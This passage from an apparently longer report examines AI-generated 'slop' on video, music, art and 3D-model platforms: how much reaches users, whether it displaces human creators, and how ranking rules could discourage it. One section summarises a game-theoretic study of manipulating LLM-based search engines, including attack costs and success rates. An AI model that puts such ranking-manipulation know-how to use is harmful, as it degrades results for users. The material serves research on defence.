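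Claude also saw only the query and the document. It could judge whether a tent's stated weight was plausible, but it had no product specification to check it against, so a document with plausible but false claims can still get a high accuracy score.

Simulated viewers are similarly limited in representing what people want. In the digital twin, a viewer who watches more than 80% of a video comes to prefer videos like it. Someone who finishes a video and regrets watching it will be shown more like it, and this will count as a success in the results.

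## How much generated content reaches audiences and what it displaces

On a real platform, researchers can count generated items, check whether anyone watches them and look for human creators who have lost out. The most widely quoted count of what people see comes from the *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, which sells video-editing software and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

### What a new account sees

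For a report with data from October 2025, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and scrolled through 500 Shorts. The first 16 were free of slop, but 104 of the 500 (21%) were AI-generated. In May 2026 the company repeated the test on TikTok and classed 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI slop (*The TikTok AI Slop Report*).

Kapwing concludes that TikTok shows new users nearly three times as much slop as YouTube, but its tests of the two platforms were seven months apart and seem to have used different standards. The YouTube report defines slop as careless, low-quality content made with automatic tools to farm views or subscribers or to sway political opinion. The TikTok test counted anything with obviously AI-generated visuals, which would include a carefully made animation.

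The YouTube report also classed 165 of the 500 Shorts (33%) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video that is often AI-generated. This group probably overlaps with the 21% classed as AI-generated, so adding the two figures to get 54% would count some videos twice. Ammon News' *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users* describes brainrot as a category that includes AI slop. If so, the total is 165, of which 61 were not AI-generated. Kapwing's headline, which puts slop or brainrot at 21–33% of the feed, also fits this total better than 54%. But the company doesn't report the overlap, so some generated videos may have fallen outside the brainrot count.

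If each video were an independent draw, chance would move these percentages by about four points either way. The uncertainty is larger than that because each test used a single account, and a feed adapts to what its user watches. A tester who lingers on a strange video out of professional interest may be shown more like it, and Kapwing doesn't report how long its testers watched. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* also notes that people assigned the labels by eye, which is subjective.

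Kapwing also labelled 10,742 videos that TikTok featured on the pages of popular hashtags. The share of slop varied enormously by subject:

| Category | AI slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

Only three of the 100 videos under the hashtag #cartoonkids were human-made, but in 11 of the 20 categories, at most a tenth of the videos were slop.

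### What experienced users see

These differences suggest that what an experienced user sees depends heavily on their interests. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, measured how quickly TikTok's feed adapts. They created accounts that each watched every video on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and skipped the rest. They then copied each account's history onto new accounts, so that accounts with the same history could then behave differently.

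Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped the topic and others marked its videos "Not Interested". Both methods made the topic appear less often, and the button usually worked better. But when accounts went back to watching the topic, it often took over their feeds again. None of the topics was generated content. If slop behaves the same way, occasionally watching a cat drama to the end may undo the effect of rejecting many others.

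*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) audited synthetic images in TikTok and Instagram search results in Spain, Germany and Poland. It gives feeds' dependence on user behaviour as a reason to study search results instead. Using search results makes users easier to compare, but the audit doesn't measure what feeds recommend to them.

The closest evidence on experienced users comes from music. Deezer, a French streaming service, has a tool that detects fully AI-generated tracks. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74% of people who stream music thought they had none.

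A large music library is likely to contain at least one generated track even if such tracks are rare. If one track in a thousand is generated, a library of 850 tracks has a 57% chance of containing at least one. A detector that wrongly flagged one human track in a thousand would also flag at least one track in 57% of libraries that size, even if none contained generated music. The finding suggests that generated tracks may be widespread, but it does not show that people listen to them often.

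### Sixty-three billion views

Kapwing's largest figures come from its review of the 100 top trending YouTube channels in each country, about 15,000 in total. Ammon News reported that Kapwing found 278 channels, just under 2%, that contained only AI slop. Those 278 channels had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers in total, and Kapwing estimated their combined revenue at about $117 million a year.

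Kapwing found 20 slop channels among the top 100 in Pakistan, 14 in Egypt, 11 in South Korea and nine in the United States. South Korea's 11 had 8.45 billion views, nearly a quarter of them from a single channel that shows photorealistic wild animals losing fights to cute pets. The report doesn't give total views for the non-slop channels, so the 63 billion views can't be converted into a share of viewing.

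Some of these views may also come from videos that were not generated. The Decoder describes a Pakistani channel in the Kapwing data, "The AI World", which used real flood footage before it began generating disaster videos. Its older videos had already drawn millions of views.

The revenue figures are less reliable than the view counts. Kapwing took them from the statistics site Social Blade, which multiplies a channel's annual views by an average rate, and used the midpoint of each estimate. The most-viewed channel is India's Bandar Apna Dost, which features a realistic monkey in human situations. Its estimated revenue is $4.25 million a year on 2.07 billion views, or about $2 per thousand views.

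The $117 million revenue estimate for the 278 channels could be several times too high. At $2 per thousand views, Mark Lawrence I Garilao's kitten channel would have earned about $1 million from its 500 million views. But Garilao's best month brought in $9,000, and earning $1 million at that pace would take more than nine years. One channel isn't enough to establish the right rate for all 278, but the estimate also assumes that every channel carries advertising.

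According to The Decoder, the ten highest earners account for an estimated $33.6 million, or 29% of the total. The average of about $420,000 per channel is therefore a poor guide to what a typical slop channel earns, and a worse one for the many that never trend.

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) investigated a network of more than two dozen YouTube channels. Synthetic presenters read what looked like legitimate news, with invented events mixed in. One video reported destruction that never happened. The channels had close to two million subscribers and about a thousand views per subscriber, which suggests that many viewers came across the videos without subscribing.

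### Ranking or supply

A feed full of generated videos could mean that the recommender favors them, or simply that people upload a lot of them. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to compare two shares:

amplification = generated share of what users see / generated share of eligible uploads

Suppose generated videos make up 59% of a new TikTok feed. The recommender shows them about three times as often as random selection would if they are 20% of eligible uploads, but only 0.74 times as often if they are 80%.

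Kapwing acknowledges that only Google can say which explanation applies to YouTube. The new-account tests therefore show that generated content reached the accounts, but not that ranking caused this. Kapwing also reports that TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but without the total number of videos, we can't calculate what share that is.

The Pakistani flood channel provides a more direct comparison. The Decoder reports that the channel still publishes its older kind of video, but that these reach far fewer people than its generated ones. The channel and the subject are the same, so neither explains the gap. However, the generated videos also seem more sensational, with titles like "Poor People, Poor Family", and sensational human-made videos might have done just as well.

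An amplification ratio above 1 wouldn't prove that a recommender favours content because it is generated. The recommender might be responding to bright colours, short running times or a cliffhanger every ten seconds. The traffic that ByteDance reserves for testing advertisements could help distinguish between these explanations. If viewers saw generated and human-made videos at random, the platform could compare their reactions to each kind with how often the ordinary feed showed it.

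### Deezer's uploads and streams

Deezer publishes generated tracks' share of both its uploads and its listening. It received about 10,000 generated tracks a day in January 2025, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025). WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reports that the number had doubled to 20,000, or 18% of uploads, by April. The table gives later figures.

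| | Generated tracks per day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% | under 3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

The January figures come from Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. The April figures come from Vice's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams As AI Music Uploads Reach Millions* and Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), and the October figures from Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that generated tracks first passed half of daily uploads in July. All the numbers depend on Deezer's own detector, which the company also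 licenses to others.

Most of this small share of streams didn't come from listeners. Fraudsters upload tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties. According to Music In Africa, Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of all streams. If the 85% still holds, genuine plays of generated tracks make up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

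At least two-thirds of the fraudulent streams, however, were of tracks other than generated music. Generated music made up 3% of streams, and 85% of those were fraudulent, which would account for about 2.6 percentage points of the 8% of all streams that were fraudulent.

Comparing half of uploads with 1–3% of streams also exaggerates how little people listen to generated tracks. The upload figure covers only new tracks, while the stream figure covers the whole catalogue, including decades of hits. If tracks less than a year old got 10% of all streams and half of those tracks were generated, generated tracks would get only 5% of streams even if they did as well as other new releases.

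Deezer also leaves detected tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. The low share therefore shows that uploads can grow ninefold without a comparable rise in listening when the tracks aren't recommended, but not whether Deezer's listeners would reject generated music if it were recommended to them.

### What buyers pay for on CGTrader

CGTrader is a marketplace where customers, including game developers, film editors and owners of 3D printers, pay for 3D models. Tangermann (2026), in *The Economy Has Spoken*, reports that generated items make up one in six of its models but bring in only $1 of every $90 in revenue. The average generated model therefore earns about one-eighteenth as much as the average non-generated model.

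Some of that gap may reflect price and age. If generated models cost a fifth as much as the others, they would sell a little over a quarter as often. Many were also uploaded recently and have had less time to sell. But customers' complaints support the company's view that quality is a problem. In its survey, 20% said they had tried AI and found it not good enough, and only 4% of people who buy models for 3D printing said it works well. A flaw that nobody would notice in a picture can make a print fail.

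Based on the revenue figure, human sellers would have lost only about 1% of the marketplace's revenue even if every dollar spent on generated models would otherwise have gone to them. This estimate leaves out customers who now generate a model themselves instead of visiting CGTrader, and the time buyers spend looking past items they don't want. Tangermann quotes the company acknowledging that ranking can affect that time, but the figures don't separate the effect of ranking on sales from that of buyers' preferences.

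### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

The most detailed evidence of displacement comes from Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art with more than 100 million registered users. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied what happened after October 3, 2022, when Anlatan added an image generator to its writing service, NovelAI. The generator made good single illustrations but could not reliably keep a character's hair and clothes consistent across a comic's panels. In November 2022, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics.

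This difference allowed Kim and colleagues to use comic artists as a comparison group. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among illustrators with the change among comic artists over the same months. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a holiday or a fall in Pixiv's overall traffic, cancels out. The data covered about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. The model was

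log(expected uploads) = creator effect + franchise-and-month effect + β · (illustrator after launch)

The creator effect accounts for some people always posting more than others. The franchise-and-month effect accounts for events such as a new Naruto series, which would raise interest in both Naruto illustrations and Naruto comics. The estimate of β was −0.107, and since e<sup>−0.107</sup> is about 0.899, illustrators posted 10.1% less than they would have had they followed the comic artists' trend. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 5% to 15%.

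| Illustrators | Change in uploads relative to comic artists |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| Non-commercial | −9.4% |
| Commercial | −14.3% |
| Most productive 1% | about −15% |
| Rest of the more productive half | −7% to −10% |
| Less productive half | about +7% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that less productive illustrators may have posted more because AI helped them with sketches or details. They class creators as commercial if most of their posts link to sites that sell subscriptions, books and the like. The drop in uploads is larger for commercial illustrators only if, without NovelAI, they would have shared in a rise seen among commercial comic artists. After the launch, commercial comic artists' uploads rose by about 12% relative to those of other comic artists. Commercial illustrators' uploads held up about 6% better than other illustrators', but fell well behind those of commercial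 comic artists.

Attention to illustrations on Pixiv fell more than output did. Measured by bookmarks, which viewers use to save posts, monthly attention per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics, depending on the details of the statistical model.

Part of this gap could come from viewers moving to comics. If bookmarks per illustration fell by 25% and bookmarks per comic rose by 5%, the estimated fall would be about 29%. The estimate could also be too low, because comics faced some AI competition too. Bookmarks had already diverged two months before the launch, when a large comics market took place, although the trends were otherwise similar.

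Kim and colleagues then compared franchises by dividing the number of generated illustrations posted each month after the launch by the number of illustrations posted each month before it. Their estimates imply that in a franchise where this ratio was 0.5, bookmarks per post fell about 38% further than in one where it was 0.1. Uploads fell about 6% further, but the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.075). The difference in bookmarks supports competition as an explanation, because a general dislike of AI would have affected artists in every franchise. The franchises weren't chosen at random, though, and those that attracted AI users may have differed in other ways.

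Only 0.49% of established illustrators adopted the generator as their main method, although others may have used it for sketches. Nearly 90% of generated illustrations came from people who joined after the launch, and these newcomers posted 15.3 items a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. Most of the game-theoretic models leave out this difference in volume.

Generated pictures could take attention from handmade ones even if each was less popular. In their first few months, established creators' generated illustrations each received about 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for their other illustrations. If the newcomers' generated pictures did as well, the average newcomer would have collected about eight times as many bookmarks as the average established illustrator, solely by posting more pictures.

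The study's evidence concerns a sudden increase in supply and doesn't show that Pixiv's ranking caused these losses. Many viewers find pictures by searching for tags, and subscribers can sort the results by popularity. But Kim and colleagues did not observe the order in which viewers saw posts, so they can't tell whether human artists' work became harder to find or viewers preferred something else.

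The data also end in March 2023, and the comparison relied on a weakness of one early generator. Comic artists might be less protected today, because generated characters such as Garilao's kitten and his muscular father now recur across many clips.

### Posting less, leaving and losing income

The 10.1% decline in posting on Pixiv is among artists who kept posting after NovelAI launched. The data include each artist only from their first post to their last, so someone who quit for good at the launch drops out instead of counting as posting nothing. Total human output may therefore have fallen further. More than 109,000 illustrators who mainly posted non-AI work joined after the launch, but without a figure for earlier months, it isn't clear whether that was more or fewer than usual.

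Creators may also post less to protect their work. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies that found declines of 21% to 38% among professional and highly productive creators. One followed photographers after AI developers had trained on their pictures, and another followed digital artists after platforms introduced image generators. If these creators were keeping their work out of training data, their audience might not have shrunk. The remedy would then be to give creators control over training, as in the models of data sharing, and changes to ranking wouldn't help much.

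*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Fu, 2026) examines two Chinese art platforms that took opposite positions on generative AI. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator. They became more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated art, at least in the short term. The study treats each event as a signal of the platform's stance on generative AI. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026) credits the study to Fu, Hongxian Huang and Anindya Ghose.

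That signal could change behaviour before generated pictures take anyone's audience. A ban also reduces competition, so the results don't separate the effect of the signal from the effect of competition. Some of the extra activity on Graffiti Kingdom may have come from artists who were posting less elsewhere, in which case the ban would have moved human work without increasing it. Neither result depends on a change in ranking.

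Evidence on lost income is thinner. Bookmarks help Pixiv artists find paying subscribers, but Kim and colleagues didn't observe what the artists earned. In music, artists can lose income without losing listeners because, as WIPO explains, royalties come from a limited pool. Suppose a service divides €100 million in proportion to streams. Generated tracks with 2% of the streams would take €2 million from everyone else, even if all those streams came from bots and no human musician lost a play.

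Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects before it pays royalties. If it caught them all, generated tracks would receive only about €150,000 to €450,000 from such a pool. A much larger figure often cited in this debate comes from a study by CISAC, which represents authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. The study forecasts that nearly 25% of creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion, according to Wendel. Companies in the industry, including Deezer, participated in the forecast, which does not measure losses so far.

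Kapwing's $117 million figure doesn't measure income lost by human creators, because nobody knows how many of the 63 billion views they would otherwise have received.

### Quality and variety for users

Displacement can leave users no worse off if they like what replaces the old content. Wendel reports that in a 2025 Ipsos survey for Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people failed to tell two generated songs and a real one apart. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, about one person in eight would have passed by flipping a coin for each song. Only 3% passed, so the songs may have been chosen to be especially confusing. Still, the result suggests that many people can't reliably avoid generated music by ear.

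People's stated opinions of AI music are less favourable. In the 2026 survey, 54% of all respondents expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic music to streaming services, according to Wendel. Among people who stream music, 41% wanted to filter out fully generated tracks, but 61% would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. Michigan Public describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November as views changed from positive to negative. About a third of respondents were indifferent. These attitudes may reflect concern for musicians as much as disappointment with the songs, so they are an uncertain guide to whether listeners are worse off.

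Factual errors are easier to judge than matters of taste. One video that Kapwing found under a preschool hashtag uses Sesame Street characters to teach counting, but the numbers don't match the cookies. A child who watches it instead of a correct lesson is worse off. But human creators make mistakes too, and Kapwing didn't measure how many errors the slop contained or compare it with the videos it replaced.

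The effect on variety may differ between individual artists and a whole platform. Kim and colleagues found that the 15% of illustrators most exposed to AI competition began working on more franchises. On a separate measure based on tags, the most exposed 15% also used fewer of the tags that AI users favored, cutting their share from about 20% to 18%. This resembles the move to niches in some of the models. But if a Pokémon artist and a Naruto artist each start drawing the other's franchise, both have diversified and the site offers the same mix as before. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zhou and Lee that found a decline in collective novelty, so a group's work can become less original even while some members try new subjects.

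## Changing what the ranking rewards

A platform that wants less low-quality generated content can change its ranking signals, the way its recommender learns, or the rule that turns scores into attention. Creators will adapt to any of these changes, so a new signal helps only if making good content is easier for them than faking the signal.

### The cost of faking a signal

Suppose a feed promotes tent reviews that show signs of real testing, such as photographs and measurements. Testing a tent and writing the review costs $200, while faking the evidence by hand costs $300. A generator then cuts the cost of faking to $2. It also cuts the cost of an honest review to $150 by helping with the writing, but someone still has to test the tent. Faking is now cheaper than testing, so the ranking rewards fake reviews even though the platform hasn't changed it.

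Making fakes slightly more expensive may not help. In the game where producers can invest in both quality and gaming, content got worse as gaming became more expensive, until gaming cost more than improving quality.

Detection adds to the cost of faking. If the platform catches a fake with probability d and the creator then loses L, faking costs $2 + d · L on average. A 15% chance of losing an account worth $1,000 would deter a creator. But if a replacement account costs $20, faking costs at most $22, even when the platform catches every fake.

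### Surveys and quality scores

Platforms can ask viewers about an item they have just seen, for example whether it was worth their time. They can also score items for quality, using paid raters, a classifier or the item's history. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence on such signals collected at a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Five of those platforms already used surveys about individual items.

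Few viewers get a survey, so the platform trains a model to predict everyone else's answers and adds the predictions to the ranking score. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook did this for political posts with its "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it used clicks on the X in the corner of a post to predict which posts people would dislike. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of what Facebook called viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

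Survey answers are hard to fake because the platform chooses whom to ask. An operator with 1,000 bots among 100 million users would supply about one answer in 100,000. The platform's predictions of those answers are easier to manipulate. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which means they explain about 4% of the variation. A generator trained to raise the predicted answer could do so in many ways without pleasing anyone. The platform could limit this by surveying more viewers of the items that score highest. Surveys could still miss misinformation, because viewers who believe a video about a miracle cure may sincerely call it worth their time.

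Quality scores vary more in how easily a generator can raise them. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice", and a generator can easily produce text in that style. Facebook has used a website's traffic from elsewhere and its position in the web's network of links, which take longer to build up, but good new websites lack these too. Scores for originality have probably lost value. In 2019 Facebook found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular pages for American identity groups, mainly by reposting copied material. Today those people could use a generator to rewrite every post.

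Signals that users can send whenever they like are also open to abuse. Some people report posts to push them down the ranking, and platforms have responded by limiting the influence of reports or estimating how much to trust each user.

These experiments measure how viewers respond before creators adapt. If 1% of viewers see a new ranking, creators still get 99% of their views under the old one and have little reason to change what they make.

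### Approval from groups that usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking promotes items that people on different sides of a divide both approve of. As a simplified example, suppose there are two political groups of equal size. Post A is approved by 80% of one group and 5% of the other, and post B by 40% of each. Ranking by average approval puts A first, with 42.5% against 40%. Ranking by the product of the two groups' approval rates puts B first, with 0.16 against 0.04.

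An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much better in quality, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Twitter's researchers found that fact-checking notes chosen for engagement from diverse users scored higher for helpfulness and for correcting false information. Facebook also tried using negative reactions from diverse users to identify accounts that post low-quality content, which raised quality ratings by more than 2% compared with a control group.

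Bridging makes approval harder to fake, because it also has to come from the group hostile to the post. For post A to rank as high as B, its owner would need about 190 fake accounts that the platform places in that group. Each account needs a plausible history, though language models can help write one.

Bridging is better suited to reducing outrage than to filtering out slop. A generated story about a betrayed cat offends neither side, so it could pass easily. The evidence for bridging also comes mainly from comments and notes, and doesn't show how video creators would adapt or whether advertising revenue would rise.

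### Dropping creators who fall below a standard

Under standard learning algorithms, creators gradually stop making an effort. Hu and colleagues propose that the platform permanently stop recommending any creator whose work falls below a quality threshold.

The threshold can't be too high, or creators will prefer to be dropped. Suppose P creators share the recommendations equally, each recommendation is worth 1, work of quality q costs q<sup>c</sup>, and creators value each period at β times the one before. A creator who makes no effort saves q<sup>c</sup> now but loses a profit of 1/P − q<sup>c</sup> in every later period. Over a long horizon, effort is worthwhile if q<sup>c</sup> is at most β/P, so the highest threshold the platform can enforce is

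q = (β / P)<sup>1/c</sup>

With β = 0.9 and c = 2, this is 0.67 for two creators, 0.09 for a hundred and about 0.001 for a million. The threat weakens as the number of creators grows because each one has less to lose.

A second rule avoids this by giving each creator an individual standard and, in effect, a reserved audience. If all users have the same taste, the rule can sustain a quality of about 0.95 with the same β and c, however many creators there are, by recommending only one of them. When tastes differ, it can lead creators to specialize in different groups of users.

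Both rules are supported only by theory, and they assume that the platform measures quality accurately and that the set of creators is fixed. If the platform wrongly failed 1% of good items, half of honest creators would be dropped after 69 items each. An operator who can easily open new accounts loses little when one is dropped.

### Paying for what an item adds

Even when quality is easy to observe, creators may all chase the same audience. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a game about trends and niches.

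Suppose there are 100 creators and 200 viewers. A popular trend appeals to 101 viewers, and each of the other 99 likes a different niche. Each creator chooses one subject, at no cost. The platform shows each viewer one item and rewards creators for views. If all the creators follow the trend, each gets 1.01 views on average. A creator who moved to a niche would get only 1, so nobody moves and 99 viewers find nothing they like. One creator on the trend and 99 in niches would satisfy all 200 viewers.

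Yao and colleagues prove that all creators follow the trend under any reward rule with two common properties: better matches earn more, and total rewards never fall when one creator improves. If viewers pay attention to the top K items, their welfare is then at most

K / (K + 1)

of the best possible, once there are many creators. That is half for K = 1 and 91% for K = 10. The loss is greater if viewers pay more attention to the top of the list.

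Their solution is to let total rewards fall when too many creators serve the same people. Let σ<sub>1</sub> be the highest match score for a viewer, σ<sub>2</sub> the next, and so on down to σ<sub>n</sub>, with σ<sub>n+1</sub> = 0. In the simplest version, the creator ranked i gets

reward<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>k=i</sub><sup>n</sup> f<sub>k</sub> · (σ<sub>k</sub> − σ<sub>k+1</sub>)

where the weights f<sub>k</sub> never increase down the list. In the full version, each weight can also vary with the score. If f<sub>1</sub> = 1 and the other weights are zero, the winner's reward is the lead over the runner-up. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give the winner 0.4, but if the runner-up improves to 0.8, the winner gets only 0.1. Improving never reduces a creator's own reward, only the rewards of others. In the trend game, two equally good creators on the trend would both earn nothing, so all but one move to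 niches.

If the weights match the attention viewers give each position, a creator's reward under the formula equals what viewers would lose if the creator's item disappeared and the items below it moved up. Any switch that raises a creator's profit then raises total welfare by the same amount. At least one equilibrium therefore has the highest possible welfare, although creators could settle in a worse one. In the trend game, every equilibrium is optimal.

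This would suit a platform full of near-identical clips, since each adds almost nothing and would earn almost nothing. But the rule depends on accurate match scores, so producers can still earn more by inflating theirs. Under the lead-over-the-runner-up version, a rival can also post an equally good copy of a hit, and then both earn zero. If the copy costs nothing to make, the rival can wipe out a competitor's income for free.

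The evidence for the rule is theoretical, supported by simulations. The problem may be small in a long feed. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that ordinary ranking loses at most a small fraction of user welfare, depending on the number of items recommended (K) and how randomly users choose among them. The proof assumes that creators compete for engagement and learn well from experience.

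In one version of the reward rule, the platform pays no cash and instead uses each item's reward as the probability of showing it. But if the best match scores 0.8, the platform has to show nothing 20% of the time, and a platform that sells advertising has little reason to accept that.

### A field test with under-served viewers

A related idea has reached a real feed. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, argue that creators crowd around popular tastes partly because they can't see what other viewers want. Their algorithm gives each group of viewers a weight w and updates it regularly:

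new w ∝ w · e<sup>−α · (group's average satisfaction)</sup>

With α = 0.5, if one group's satisfaction is 0.8 and another's is 0.2, each update raises the second group's weight relative to the first's by 35%. If satisfaction doesn't change, the second group's weight is about 4.5 times the first's after five updates. The platform can use the weights to pay creators more for serving neglected viewers, or to choose those viewers' items from a larger pool so that more creators discover this audience.

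In simulations with 2,000 viewers and 200 creators, choosing from a larger pool made every group better off. A three-week test of this method on a leading short-video platform then showed statistically significant gains in overall engagement and content diversity.

The test measured satisfaction by likes per showing, so it doesn't establish whether users were better off in ways that engagement misses. Three weeks is also a short time for creators to change subject. The researchers cite a correlation of 0.2 between how much a topic was shown and how much creators made about it as evidence that creators respond to traffic, but a topic becoming popular for other reasons would produce the same correlation. Still, because engagement rose, an advertising-funded platform could adopt the method without immediately losing revenue.

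### Diversified results

Search engines often diversify their results so that one page of links serves people with different interests. Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues asked in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (June 2026) whether competing publishers would settle on different documents or keep rewriting them.

The analysis covers two methods, both of which count relevance. The coverage method also favours documents on interests that higher-ranked results have served poorly, while the novelty method also favours documents that differ from those already chosen. The proposed remedy is to score each document by exactly the benefit it brings users at its position.

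| Ranking method | Publishers | Do they settle? | On different documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, balanced interests | Any number | Yes | No |
| Coverage, unbalanced interests | 3 or more | Not always | – |
| Novelty | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Novelty | 3 or more | Not always | Yes, if they settle |
| Adjusted coverage, balanced interests | Any number | Yes | No |
| Adjusted coverage, two unbalanced interests | Any number | Yes | Yes |
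| Adjusted novelty | Any number | Yes | Yes |

Coverage can fail because a compromise document serves everyone equally. Suppose half the people searching for a phone care about price and half about colour. Price is at 0, colour is at 1, and a document's match with each interest is 1 minus the squared distance between them. A document at 0.5 matches both interests at 0.75, which leaves a gap of 0.25 for each. The next publisher earns more by copying that document (0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19) than by writing only about price (0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125). Under the novelty method, a copy earns nothing.

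These results are purely theoretical and assume that publishers know the ranking function. Novelty is also easy to fake when the platform can't measure relevance well, since a generator can make a document different without making it more useful. If publishers never stop revising their documents, easier rewriting would let them revise faster.

### Exploration and the value of more content

A recommender explores when it shows items other than those it expects a user to like most. In the earlier example of two creators with one fan each, precise matching reduced how much they posted. The full trade-off is:

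| Showings that match the viewer's taste | Items per creator |
|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.39 |
| 88% | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.09 |

Yao and colleagues prove that, for viewers with the same tastes, more precise matching always raises satisfaction now and, beyond some point, lowers total output. They propose choosing the level of exploration that maximizes

satisfaction + λ · output

where λ is the value of an extra item. In simulations with λ = 0.5, this improved the total by more than 20% over almost completely precise matching. The best policy explored more with viewers who were easy to please.

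The best policy depends heavily on λ. In the two-creator example, it matches 75% of showings if λ = 1, but matches as precisely as possible if λ is 0.5 or less. Generators make extra items abundant, which presumably lowers their value and weakens the case for exploring to encourage more posting. Random exposure also fails the cost-of-faking test because it rewards posting in volume.

Some field evidence suggests that the exposure creators get affects how much they produce. Yao and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues on a large video-sharing network, where recommending popular items increased viewing but could reduce production. On another leading video platform, creators whose work got extra exposure made significantly more videos without a loss of quality. A platform that sells advertising loses some engagement when it explores, and gains later only if the additional content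 brings people back.

### Why limiting manipulation may not deter it

Hu (2025) shows in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* that blocking more attempts at manipulation can fail to discourage them when competitors can retaliate.

Two companies share a market worth 1 per period. Either can try to manipulate a search engine's ranking at a cost c, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. If one company attacks, the other attacks in every later period, and so does the first. When both attacks succeed, search results get worse and the market shrinks to a fraction β of its value. If companies value each period at δ times the one before, the total gain from starting an attack is

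[(1 − δ)p − δ(1 − β)p² − 2c] / [2(1 − δ)]

With δ = 0.8, β = 0.4 and c = 0.005, the formula gives:

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Gain from starting an attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | −0.55 |
| 50% | −0.08 |
| 20% | +0.03 |
| 5% | −0.003 |

A defence that cuts the success rate from 90% to 20% makes attacking profitable, because the resulting conflict does less damage. If attackers can choose the strength of their attack, they aim for a success rate of about 21%, so capping it at 30% changes nothing. Doubling the cost of an attack to slightly over 0.01 would remove the gain at every success rate.

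Real attacks may be cheaper than that. Hu reports that one group's experiments cost roughly $15 to $450 in computing, depending on the provider. If the searches are worth $100,000 in profit per period, even $450 is 0.0045 on this scale.

The paradox depends on two companies seeing and punishing each other's attacks. In a feed with thousands of anonymous creators, retaliation is much less likely. Without retaliation, the gain from attacking rises steadily with the success rate, so limiting success does help. Hu's result is theoretical and concerns search, but it supports measures that make attempts more expensive.

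### Secret and open ranking rules

The argument for secrecy is that creators can't target a signal they don't know about. Secrecy protects signals that are easy to fake, such as a preferred length or style. It matters less for signals that are hard to fake, because knowing that a feed rewards real tent tests doesn't make the tests any easier to do.

Keeping the ranking formula secret means producers must spend money to find out what it rewards, and large operators can spread that cost over more videos. Suppose it takes $10,000 of test uploads to discover what a feed rewards. That is $1 per video for an operator with 10,000 videos, but $100 per video for a person with 100. Secrecy can therefore put small creators at a disadvantage while barely slowing content farms. Agents trained on one ranker also did well under others they had never seen, so an operator may not need to know the real formula.

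Openness lets outsiders check what a platform is doing and lets users debate choices they might otherwise not know about, such as how it words survey questions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms can test different wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

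A platform can also suggest subjects to creators, as in the simulations with genre suggestions, without publishing how it scores items. Suggestions give a spammer less to exploit than a published list of scoring weights would.

The workshop found no strong evidence that transparency affects whether users stay. One platform reported that explanations such as "person X also clicked Y" increased engagement and retention, but it attributed the increase to the social nature of the explanations. Advertising-funded platforms therefore have no clear financial reason to disclose their ranking rules or keep them secret.

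### What an advertising-funded platform gains

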